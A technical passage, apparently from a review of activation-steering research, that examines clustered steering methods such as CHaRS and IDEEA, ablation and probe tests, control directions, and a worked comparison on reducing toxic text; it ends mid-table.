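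Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼgⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

Column j of the plan adds up to qⱼ, so the first sum is Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ = m₀. The second sum is m₁, so the average displacement is m₀ − m₁, the difference of means with its sign reversed. This holds however the plan pairs the clusters, as long as its row and column totals are correct.

Sending each toxic cluster to its nearest harmless cluster can break the identity. The toxic cluster at (2, 0) is equally far from both harmless clusters. If all its points went to the harmless cluster at (0, 1), that cluster would receive 80% of the toxic points instead of 50%, and the average displacement would be (−1.3, 0.2).

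### What the basic construction leaves in a direction

The fully spread plan sends every toxic cluster to the harmless mean, so its displacements are the basic directions rᵢ with the sign reversed. Comparing this plan with the optimal plan shows a weakness of subtracting one reference mean from every centre.

Suppose one toxic cluster consists mostly of commas and is centred at (10, 1). Commas in harmless comments are centred at (10, 0), and the harmless mean is (0, 0). Subtracting the harmless mean from the cluster centre gives the basic direction, (10, 1), which mostly represents the difference between commas and other tokens. Subtracting the harmless comma centre instead gives (0, 1), which is the difference between commas in toxic and harmless text. The two directions have a cosine of about 0.1.

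Clusters of single tokens are especially likely to have this problem. Most of Makarov's largest clusters consisted of function words and other common words. He compared a sharp plan, which sent each toxic cluster to about two harmless clusters, with a blurred plan, which spread each over about 25. With both plans, he steered each token mainly according to its nearest clusters. The sharp plan typically pushed prompt tokens sideways, at right angles to the difference of means, by 0.29 to 0.44 times the length of that difference. The blurred plan increased this to between 0.72 and 0.94. Makarov suggests that the extra sideways push may be why the blurred plan ruined the generated text at high strength, but he didn't test this.

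Researchers can also use paired texts to remove such differences. If each toxic comment has a harmless rewrite with otherwise similar wording, they can subtract one text's hidden state from the other's before clustering. Abdullaev and colleagues contrast CHaRS with ACT, an earlier method that needs paired data, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. CHaRS doesn't need pairs, but its matching depends on distances between clusters, which may reflect differences unrelated to the wording.

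### When a clustered map differs from one direction

The plan determines each cluster's displacement, but the weights wᵢ(x) determine how much of each displacement a token receives. Subtracting the identity from the formula for the push gives

push on x = (m₀ − m₁) + Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)dᵢ

If a token's weights equal the occupancies, the push is exactly the reversed difference of means, and neither the clustering nor the plan affects it.

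In the CHaRS code, a cluster's weight is proportional to pᵢ exp(−D/(bM)). Here D is the squared distance from x to the cluster's centre, M is the median of these squared distances, and b is a bandwidth that the code sets to 1. For a token at (0, −1) in the example, the cheapest plan gives:

| Bandwidth b | Weights of the three clusters | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.22 | (−1.28, −0.37) |
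| 1 | 0.43, 0.10, 0.47 | (−0.96, −0.18) |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | (0.00, 0.00) |

Although the token sits exactly on a harmless cluster, it is still pushed by nearly the ordinary (−1.3, −0.4) when the bandwidth is 10, but stays where it is when the bandwidth is 0.1.

Real hidden states are less clearly separated. Makarov found that with the default CHaRS settings for toxicity (four clusters of text means), the average push differed from the difference of means by only 0.7 to 2.7% of its length. With 32 clusters of single tokens and a bandwidth of 0.1, this gap rose to 17 to 22% on the test prompts, and steering at high strength reduced toxicity more than the difference of means did. But the cluster with the most weight supplied only about a third of a typical token's push, so the map still mixed several displacements.

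The formula in the CHaRS paper gives much more even weights than the code does. It uses exp(−D/(2σ²)) and sets σ to the median squared distance, so the exponent is close to zero when distances are generally large. If two clusters have squared distances of 100 and 300 and the median is 200, the formula gives the closer one only 1.0025 times the weight of the other, while the code gives it 2.7 times the weight. Anyone implementing the method from the paper alone could therefore get almost exactly the difference of means.

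Abdullaev and colleagues also describe the plan's row totals as a better weight than cluster size, because poorly matched clusters would get less weight. But each row must add up to its cluster's occupancy, so the two weights are identical once the computation has converged.

A second version of the method, CHaRS-PCT, splits the push into its mean and the variation around it, then keeps only the largest components of that variation. Abdullaev and colleagues show that the differences between k toxic and k harmless centres vary in at most 2k − 2 dimensions. The push varies in at most k − 1, because it is a weighted average of the k displacements. With four clusters, every token receives the difference of means plus an adjustment that varies in at most three dimensions.

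CHaRS can ablate instead of adding a steering vector. It scales each token's steering vector to length 1 and removes the component of the token's activation along it. Because the direction varies between tokens, this doesn't remove any one direction from every token, and later layers may still use information along any of these directions.

### Matching clusters one to one

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses a single direction for each input instead of mixing several. The method works inside attention, where each layer has several heads that each produce a short vector. The researchers train a linear probe for every head on positive and negative examples, such as true and false answers, and steer only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

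For each head, IDEEA uses k-means to divide the positive examples and the negative examples into the same number of clusters. It then matches each positive cluster with a different negative cluster and subtracts the negative centre from the positive one to get a direction. With six clusters on each side, there are 6! = 720 matchings. IDEEA uses the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with one another, on the grounds that they should all represent the same concept.

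This is closer to optimal transport than it looks. Every one-to-one matching of n clusters has the same plain average direction v̄, because it uses every centre once. The squared lengths of the directions vᵢ add up to

Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² = n‖v̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

The matching with the smallest total squared distance is therefore also the one whose directions vary least around their average. CHaRS would choose this matching if all clusters had equal occupancy and the method omitted its spreading term. IDEEA compares only angles, so its choice can differ, but both methods favour similar directions. High cosines between the matched directions partly result from this selection.

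For larger numbers of clusters, Wang and colleagues propose a faster search that compares each direction with the difference of means. They justify this by saying that v̄ equals the difference of means when both sides have the same number of clusters. This generally holds only if the clusters within each side also contain equal numbers of examples. Suppose 90% of the positive examples are at (1, 0) and 10% at (−3, 4), while the negative examples are split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1). The difference of means is (0.6, 0.4), but v̄ is (−1, 2), and their cosine is only 0.12. The mistake doesn't affect the main experiments, which used at most six clusters and searched all the matchings.

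Weighting the matched directions by the occupancies of the positive clusters restores the identity if every positive cluster has the same occupancy as its negative partner, but may not if the occupancies differ. Optimal transport handles unequal clusters by splitting them among several partners.

IDEEA has two rules for choosing a direction during generation. The nearest-cluster rule uses the direction of the pair containing the centre closest to the head's current vector, whichever side that centre is on. The min-perp rule uses the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the current vector, so that steering changes the vector's direction as little as possible.

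The min-perp rule has two weaknesses. It treats the zero vector as having no meaning, although Jorgensen and colleagues found that hidden states in the residual stream have a large background vector. If head vectors have one too, the rule mostly measures alignment with the background. The rule also ignores sign. For a current vector of (1, 0), it chooses (−2, 0.1) over (1, 0.5), even though the former points in almost exactly the opposite direction.

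Wang and colleagues tested both rules mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. Across six models, min-perp raised the score by 34.2% on average, compared with 16.2% for inference-time intervention, which uses one difference of means for each chosen head. Min-perp did better on four models and slightly worse on two, where the gap was smaller than the variation between test folds.

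About half of min-perp's average gain comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. On the other five models, its average gain was about 20%, compared with 6% for inference-time intervention and 21% for SEA, which applies the same projections to every input. Choosing a direction for each input therefore seems to improve on a single difference of means, but SEA's fixed projections did as well on most of these models.

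Matching clusters in advance also seems to help. Subtracting the nearest negative centre from the nearest positive one without this matching scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Using the silhouette score to set the number of clusters on each side lowered the score by another 0.041. That variant also allowed unequal numbers of clusters, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated, but the result doesn't support choosing steering clusters by how compact they are.

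## Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour

Researchers steer with a candidate direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablate it to test whether it is necessary. Both results are easy to over-interpret and need controls.

### Steering at several strengths

A steering test needs prompts that were not used to compute the direction. The researcher generates text at several steering strengths, including negative, zero and positive values, and measures the behaviour at each. If the direction controls the behaviour, positive strengths should increase it, negative strengths should reduce it, and the change should grow with the strength until the text becomes incoherent. A direction that changes the behaviour only at one extreme strength, or has the same effect with either sign, is probably just disrupting the model.

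In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reduces such a series to one number. Each test question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour, and the model gives each answer a score. Braun subtracts the other answer's score from the matching answer's score and averages the difference over the questions at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Braun then fits a straight line to these averages against strength, and its slope measures how steerable the behaviour is. For free text, a classifier or a judge has to replace the answer scores.

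If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause it in this model on this kind of prompt, but the model may not use that direction without steering. Steering can push hidden states to values that ordinary text never produces, and later layers may then respond in ways that play no part in normal processing. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

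### Ablating one direction

When a behaviour disappears after a direction is ablated, we can conclude that the model needs the information the direction represents only if ablation removed that information. Jiang (2026) checked whether it does in *Refit the Probe*, using tasks where the correct answer is known at every step. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and has to track how deeply they are nested. A third task involves combining permutations.

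Jiang trained small four-layer models of five architectures on these tasks and fitted a linear probe to predict the answer from the hidden states. He then ablated the probe's direction and fitted a fresh probe to the ablated states. In 58 of 60 runs, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's. On Dyck in a transformer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. On Parity in Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Yet the same ablation reduced the transformer's task accuracy on Dyck by about a third.

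Suppose, for example, that the model stores the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can still read y from the second number. The model then fails if its later layers use the first number, even though the answer is still there, and succeeds if they use the second, even though it does need y.

Jiang concludes that single-direction ablation supports no claim about necessity either way. That is right about the information a direction carries, but if ablating the direction lowers performance much more than ablating control directions does, the later layers depend on the direction itself. Someone who wants to control a behaviour may care mostly about that dependence. If performance doesn't drop, the test shows very little, because other directions may carry the same information or the hidden states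 may hardly vary along the ablated one. In a pretrained Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it reduced task accuracy by 0.02%, while removing a larger set of directions at the same layer reduced it by 89%.

Jiang's figures for Parity are inconsistent. The main text reports drops of 0 to 4.9% from single-direction ablation, but an appendix reports average drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer from what looks like the same intervention. The claim that ablation made Parity look unaffected depends on these figures, but the refitting result doesn't.

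Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on Dyck. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablation reduced performance most at layer 7, by about 30 percentage points. This is another reason to choose a layer by its effect on the model rather than by probe accuracy.

### What a fresh probe can find after removing a difference of means

Jiang ablated directions found with probes. Ablating a difference of means gives a different result. In the two-number example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), so ablating it removes both copies of y at once.

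The same holds more generally for logistic regression, the kind of probe that Jiang used. Ablating the difference of means makes the means of the two sets coincide. Suppose a fresh probe has weights w = 0 and gives every example the probability p, the share of positive examples. With n examples, the gradient of its loss with respect to w is

n p (m − m₁)

where m is the mean of all the ablated states and m₁ the mean of the positive ones. These are now equal, so the gradient is zero. The loss is convex, which means that a point with zero gradient is the best possible, and the fresh probe can do no better than give every example the same probability. On new texts the means won't match exactly, so a little information may remain, and a nonlinear probe may find more.

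However, this only rules out a linear probe that separates the whole toxic set from the whole harmless set. In the earlier example of two insults and two threats, the difference of means is (0, 1). Ablating it leaves the insults at (4, 0), the threats at (−4, 0) and the harmless mean at (0, 0), so a probe can still separate insults from harmless text perfectly. Removing the span of the cluster directions makes each cluster's centre equal the harmless mean, which also rules out a linear probe for each cluster. This is a good reason to remove several directions if the clusters are real kinds of toxicity.

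### Removing a whole subspace

To remove more than one copy of the answer, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Ablating all these directions while the model runs is a better test of necessity. Jiang compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same dimension, using the measure

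relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A drop of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing.

| Model and task | Directions removed | Probe accuracy left | Chance | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 of 128 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, Dyck | 100 of 128 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.586 |
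| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 of 768 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 of 768 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.418 |

The figures are averages over four runs. On Parity, the probe directions clearly matter more than random ones. On Dyck, removing random directions also causes a large drop, because 256 directions are a third of the dimensions in Pythia's layer. Without that control, the 0.92 drop on Dyck would look like stronger evidence than the 0.71 drop on Parity. Removing fewer directions gives a clearer comparison. Removing 32 probe directions lowered the small transformer's score on Dyck by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

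The two Pythia rows differ in how many directions were removed. Jiang describes both as removing 256, but the appendix table gives an average of 140 for Parity, with a standard deviation of 78. Erasure was also incomplete in most runs of the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 reached chance, and on Dyck a fresh probe still had 42% accuracy. The drops also vary a lot: Pythia's mean drop of 0.71 has a standard deviation of 0.35.

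By contrast, removing 23 directions from one small Mamba model brought the Parity probe's accuracy down to chance, but the model still solved the task. This happened at the last layer, where only normalisation and the output stage remain, so the model evidently used information that a linear probe missed.

A random subspace with as many dimensions as the probe subspace may still remove less variance when ablated. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace contains k/d of the variance in a d-dimensional space, which is 18% for 140 of 768 dimensions. The probe directions may contain much more, and removing that extra variance could cause some of the damage. To match variance for single directions, Jiang drew 10,000 random ones, kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe's, and found that ablating any of them did almost no damage. The subspace results have no such control. Cluster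 directions need one because k-means places its centres along the directions in which the data vary most.

### Control directions

For steering, random directions should match the candidates in number and length, to show how much adding any vector of that length changes the output. This is an easy test to pass, since most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little to do with anything the model represents. If none of 500 random directions does as well as the candidate, the permutation test that Jiang used gives a p-value of 1/501, or about 0.002.

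A stricter control is to shuffle the labels. The researcher pools the toxic and harmless texts, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and reruns the whole method, including the clustering and any search. The new directions still reflect topic and word type, but the labels no longer contain information about toxicity. If the method is a plain difference of means, the shuffled direction will be short. With 100 texts in each set and hidden states typically 1 unit from the mean, its length is about √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, so the researcher has to rescale it to the length of the real direction. If the difference between toxic and harmless texts is prominent, some clusters in the shuffled data may still separate them. A strong control result then means that clustering could have found the direction without the labels.

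To show that clustering adds anything, the researcher also needs to test the single difference of means with the same tuning. If they try the cluster directions at five layers and six strengths, they should try the difference of means at those same settings. Clustering still has more chances to produce a good result, because it gives 16 directions to test instead of one. Computing 16 versions of the difference of means from random subsets of the texts would make the searches more equal.

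### The cost of choosing the best result

Suppose 500 candidate directions all have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each on 100 independent prompts. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate appears to succeed about 65% of the time.

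| Equally good candidates | Best measured rate, 100 prompts each | Best measured rate, 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 59% | 53% |
| 500 | 65% | 55% |

On new prompts, the winner's expected rate is 50% again. The final result therefore has to come from a separate set of prompts, as with the choice of layer, and anyone who changes the method after seeing that result needs another new set.

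If researchers pick the best of 16 cluster directions, a fair control is the best of 16 random directions, picked by the same rule. Both should then be tested on new prompts.

### Side effects

Steering along a direction can lower measured toxicity just by ruining the text. If 40% of continuations are toxic and steering turns a random half of them all, toxic or not, into repetition, measured toxicity falls to 20%. A common measure of fluency is perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. But repetitive text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity, so repetition should be measured separately. Steering strength affects both the behaviour and the damage to the text, so two directions should be compared at strengths that leave the text equally fluent. Otherwise, one may look better only because it was applied more strongly.

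Steering may also change behaviours it was not meant to change. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Behavioral Couplings* by fine-tuning a Qwen model on documents about fictitious characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Fine-tuning alone produced neither behaviour. When the researchers steered the fine-tuned model towards the rubber-duck style, it discouraged friendship in up to 70% of its responses to questions about friendship. For two other characters, the rate of the untargeted behaviour reached 60% and 90%. Without fine-tuning on the documents, the same kind of steering never produced the untargeted behaviour.

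Because the two directions might overlap, Hahm and colleagues removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, but the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60 to 80% of responses. These figures are probably too high, since they are the highest from a sweep over layers and strengths, with only ten test questions per behaviour. The contrast with the model that had never seen the documents is still clear.

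Steering one behaviour can change another even when the cosine between their directions is low, because later layers can connect behaviours whose directions are perpendicular at one layer. Checking for these side effects requires measuring the other behaviours in the generated text.

### Variation between inputs

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. If it raises the score by 3 on 70 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 30, the score still rises by 1.5 on average. Braun calls inputs with the opposite effect anti-steerable and measured how common they were in 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others.

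Two measurements on the training examples predicted which. The first is directional agreement. For each question, Braun subtracted the hidden state for the non-matching answer from that for the matching answer. The average of these differences is the steering vector, and the agreement is the mean cosine between the individual differences and this vector. The second is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector:

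d′ = |μ₁ − μ₀| / √((v₁ + v₀)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the two groups along the vector, and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. With means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 if each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap a lot. Across the datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

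Part of this correlation may come from the length of the steering vector. If all the individual differences have length L and their mean cosine with the steering vector is c, the steering vector has length Lc, so higher agreement produces a longer vector. Braun added multiples of the vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with high agreement were steered more strongly. The individual differences were also longer in the datasets that were easier to steer. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

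Low agreement could mean that a behaviour has several kinds, each with its own direction. In the earlier example, the differences between the four toxic comments and the harmless mean have a mean cosine of 0.22 with the overall difference of means. It rises to 0.97 if insults and threats each get their own direction. But k-means tends to increase agreement even in data without groups, so a researcher should compare the increase with that in the Gaussian control. If the increase is clearly larger than in the control, the next test is whether separate directions reduce the number of inputs on which steering backfires.

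### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a direction passes all these tests, other directions may pass them too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effects can never identify it uniquely. For a small strength *a*, steering with *v* changes the model's word scores by about *a J v*, where the matrix *J* records how each score responds to each number in the hidden state. If *J u* = 0 for some vector *u*, then steering with *v* + *u* has about the same effect as steering with *v*.

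The algebra is correct, but it requires a vector u that has no effect on any prompt, and such a vector may not exist. In Gemma-2-2B, J turns 2,304 numbers into 256,128 scores, so every direction could easily affect at least one score. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ineffective directions by counting those along which the hidden states barely vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found noticeable variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But their 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, and pushing hidden states along a direction without variation can still change the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect.

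Even without that assumption, different steering vectors can have the same effect on a test score. Suppose the test measures a single score, such as toxicity, and the vector g records how the score responds to each number in the hidden state. Steering with v at strength a changes the score by about a (g · v). If g = (1, 2), the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) both change it by about 3a, although their cosine is only 0.71. In 2,304 dimensions, a researcher can alter v in 2,303 independent ways without changing its first-order effect on the score, but the altered vectors may differ in their effects on fluency and other properties of the output.

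Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component. The cosines between these two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

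Small differences do not prove that two vectors have the same effect. Showing that would take an equivalence test. Two vectors that both have little effect would also get similar scores. In a further experiment, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to the high variance of their classifiers, but they measured the difference in standard deviations, so more variance should make it smaller.

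In their test on the word scores, however, adding a perpendicular vector changed the output about as much as steering did, in ways that the formality classifier didn't detect. With Qwen and the trait of formality, steering moved the scores by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them by 57.8. The researchers take the ratio 40.9/57.8 ≈ 0.71 as evidence that perpendicular vectors are less disruptive. But replacing a vector both removes the old effect and adds a new one. If these effects are unrelated and about equally large, the total is √2 times either one, so the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 even if a perpendicular vector were as disruptive as a random one.

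Quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect on one behaviour without being interchangeable. Joad and colleagues' eleven refusal directions changed refusal rates in much the same way but led to different styles of refusal, and Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave distinct vectors that performed similarly. Successful steering therefore can't show that a cluster direction is the model's own representation of the behaviour, or that two cluster directions work independently inside the model.

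### The subspace illusion

Some researchers try to find the model's own representation by copying hidden states instead of adding a vector. In activation patching, they run the model on one input and replace a hidden state with the one from another input. They can also copy only the component along a unit vector v. If the two hidden states are x and x′, the result is

x + ((x′ − x) · v) v

If this makes the model behave as though it had received the second input, v seems to carry the information that differs between the two inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

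Their example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns an input t into the three numbers (t, 0, t) and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

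Suppose we now copy the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with the input 5 into a run with the input 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The third number, which normally carries the information, stays at 1. The output changes because the disconnected first number differs between the two inputs, and patching along v transfers part of that difference to the dormant second number.

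Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the researchers studied how it represents the order of the names. They trained a direction inside one layer's MLP so that copying along it had the largest effect. Copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the MLP's output weights ignore and the rest. The ignored part had no effect by itself and the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on combining them.

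Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. The small network shows why the question is hard to settle, because two descriptions fit it. One of them splits the hidden state into a component along v, which contributes t to the output, a component along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which contributes −t, and the third number, which contributes t. On this description, v carries the input and the other two contributions cancel.

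Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, but reply that in a real model the second description would have to mix numbers from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it unlikely that so many MLP layers contain pairs of effects that cancel exactly. The argument is plausible for MLPs but less useful for directions within the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

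They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion and present a direction there as a success. Copying activations along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. But copying the entire residual stream at that point reduced the preference by only 123.6%, so part of the effect may come from how they trained the direction.

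Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying part of a hidden state can change the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the hidden states for two inputs differ by (3, 4), and the output depends only on the first number. Copying the whole state changes the output by 3. Copying only along (2, 1)/√5 changes it by 4, and copying only along the perpendicular direction, (−1, 2)/√5, changes it by −1. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction, so the larger effect doesn't make that part a purer representation.

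Training for the largest possible effect favours directions that change the output more than replacing the whole input does. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last hidden state with a common objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. Copying activations along this direction changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

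Directions computed from means are less exposed to this problem. A dormant number has the same value in both sets, so it cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. In Makelov and colleagues' network, every difference of means or cluster direction points along (1, 0, 1), which includes the number that carries the input. Such a direction can still contain disconnected parts, which add to its length without changing the output. The risk grows when a researcher adjusts the directions or searches many combinations for the largest effect. A researcher can check for this by copying the component along the chosen direction from a toxic text into a harmless one, and comparing the effect with that of copying the whole hidden state. If copying the component has the larger effect, the excess is not evidence that the direction represents toxicity more accurately.

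## A worked case: reducing toxic text

In October 2026, Makarov tested clustered steering with several of these controls. He compared CHaRS, which shifts each token's activation by a mixture of displacements between paired toxic and harmless clusters, with the difference of means. The clusters came from k-means rather than a self-organising map, but with either method the question is whether several directions reduce toxicity better than one.

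### What the CHaRS authors claimed

Abdullaev and colleagues steered three models as the models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings used to test whether language models write toxic text. They steered at every layer, fitting each layer's map after steering the layers before it. They used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. They also measured each steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. Perplexity rises when steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

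| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, Linear-AcT | Toxic, CHaRS | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.40 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.17 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.13 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

The baseline, Linear-AcT, comes from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024). It shifts and rescales each number in the hidden state separately. Suppose one number averages 5 in toxic texts, with a standard deviation of 2, and 3 in harmless texts, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two distributions have the same shape, Linear-AcT turns a value of 7, one standard deviation above the toxic mean, into 4, one standard deviation above the harmless mean. A simpler version, Mean-AcT,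 only shifts each number, so it turns 7 into 5. This amounts to adding the difference of means to the hidden state.

With a single cluster, CHaRS becomes Mean-AcT, not Linear-AcT, so testing what the clusters add means comparing CHaRS with Mean-AcT. Abdullaev and colleagues did not do this for toxicity, and the simpler method may be just as good. Makarov points out that Rodríguez and colleagues measured 0.54% toxic continuations with Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B and 0.56% with Linear-AcT. CHaRS achieved almost exactly the same result as Mean-AcT, although figures from different runs aren't strictly comparable.

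The gain on Gemma is also tiny in absolute terms. A drop from 0.67% to 0.53% means about 1.4 fewer toxic continuations per 1,000 prompts, and the two figures' spreads overlap. The gains on Llama and Qwen are larger and clearer.

In Abdullaev and colleagues' results, CHaRS harmed general language ability slightly more than Linear-AcT did, although they conclude that it did not. CHaRS raised Wikipedia perplexity by two to five times as much as Linear-AcT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma scored 53.0 without steering, 51.8 with Linear-AcT and 50.7 with CHaRS. Because CHaRS disturbed the models more, its lower toxicity doesn't by itself show that it is the better method.

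### How Makarov set up the comparison

Makarov used the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, which were not trained as chat assistants. He fitted every map on the comments described earlier, which come from a public Jigsaw dataset. In the main experiments, he steered only the middle layer. Positive steering strengths reduce toxicity here.

Each model continued 3,000 fairly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and, as a control, 3,000 milder ones. It always chose the most probable next token and wrote up to 50 tokens. The clustered maps were tested at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and the difference of means was also tested at 4, 5 and 6.

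The main measure of toxicity was the average probability that the classifier toxic-bert gave to the label "toxic". Two other classifiers served as checks, one for offensive tweets and one for ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. JEV, a commercial model, also scored some of the maps. Makarov measured fluency by the median perplexity of the continuations under Qwen2.5-1.5B, and repetition by the share of a continuation's four-word sequences that are distinct.

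He compared the methods at equal strength and at equal toxicity. For the second comparison, he considered how fluent the text would be with the difference of means set to the strength at which it leaves as little toxicity as the map does.

In an invented example, the difference of means gives a toxicity of 0.04 and a perplexity of 6 at strength 3, and a toxicity of 0.01 and a perplexity of 8 at strength 4. A clustered map reaches a toxicity of 0.02 with a perplexity of 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, 0.02 is halfway between 0.04 and 0.01, so we estimate that the difference of means would have a perplexity of 7 at that toxicity, which is 0.5 higher than the map's. Interpolating on an ordinary scale would give 7.33 and a larger advantage for the map, so Makarov's logarithmic scale is the more cautious choice.

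He took the idea from Bhandari and Wade (2026), who studied models with compressed weights in *Steering Under Compression*. The same strength may have a different effect after compression, so for each version of a model they looked for the strength that moved the behaviour a set fraction of the way to its extreme. They then compared the versions' accuracy on maths problems at those strengths.

Bhandari and Wade also found a problem with this method. When they steered models towards shorter reasoning, the most extreme "effect" was a model that stopped at once and wrote nothing. Measuring steering as a fraction of that extreme reveals little about useful steering, so they excluded strengths at which more than 10% of the outputs failed. Measuring toxicity reduction has the same problem, because a broken continuation is rarely toxic.

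### The equivalence tests

To check the original claim, Makarov ran the CHaRS authors' code at every layer, with its default of four clusters of text means, and compared it with Mean-AcT. He expected similar results, because these settings shift each token by nearly the difference of means.

An ordinary significance test can't confirm that two methods perform alike, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test assumes that the methods differ by an important amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still be unimportant, and then computes a confidence interval for the actual difference. The two methods count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

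The interval is usually a 90% one because the test has two parts, each with a 5% risk of error. One part rules out a difference below the lower margin, and the other rules out a difference above the upper margin.

Suppose the margin is 10% either way. An interval from −15% to 12% is inconclusive because it contains differences that matter as well as zero. If the interval runs from 2% to 6%, the methods are equivalent even though the interval excludes zero, because any difference in that range is too small to matter.

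Bhandari and Wade estimated how much weight compression changed the accuracy loss from steering. The estimates were similar, at −1.0 percentage points for 8-bit weights and −1.7 for 4-bit weights. The 8-bit interval, from −2.6 to 0.7, counted as equivalent. The 4-bit interval, from −6.7 to 3.3, was three times as wide and inconclusive.

Makarov set margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The table gives the difference between CHaRS and Mean-AcT, with 90% intervals in brackets. The strengths are on a different scale from those of the single-layer experiments.

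| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
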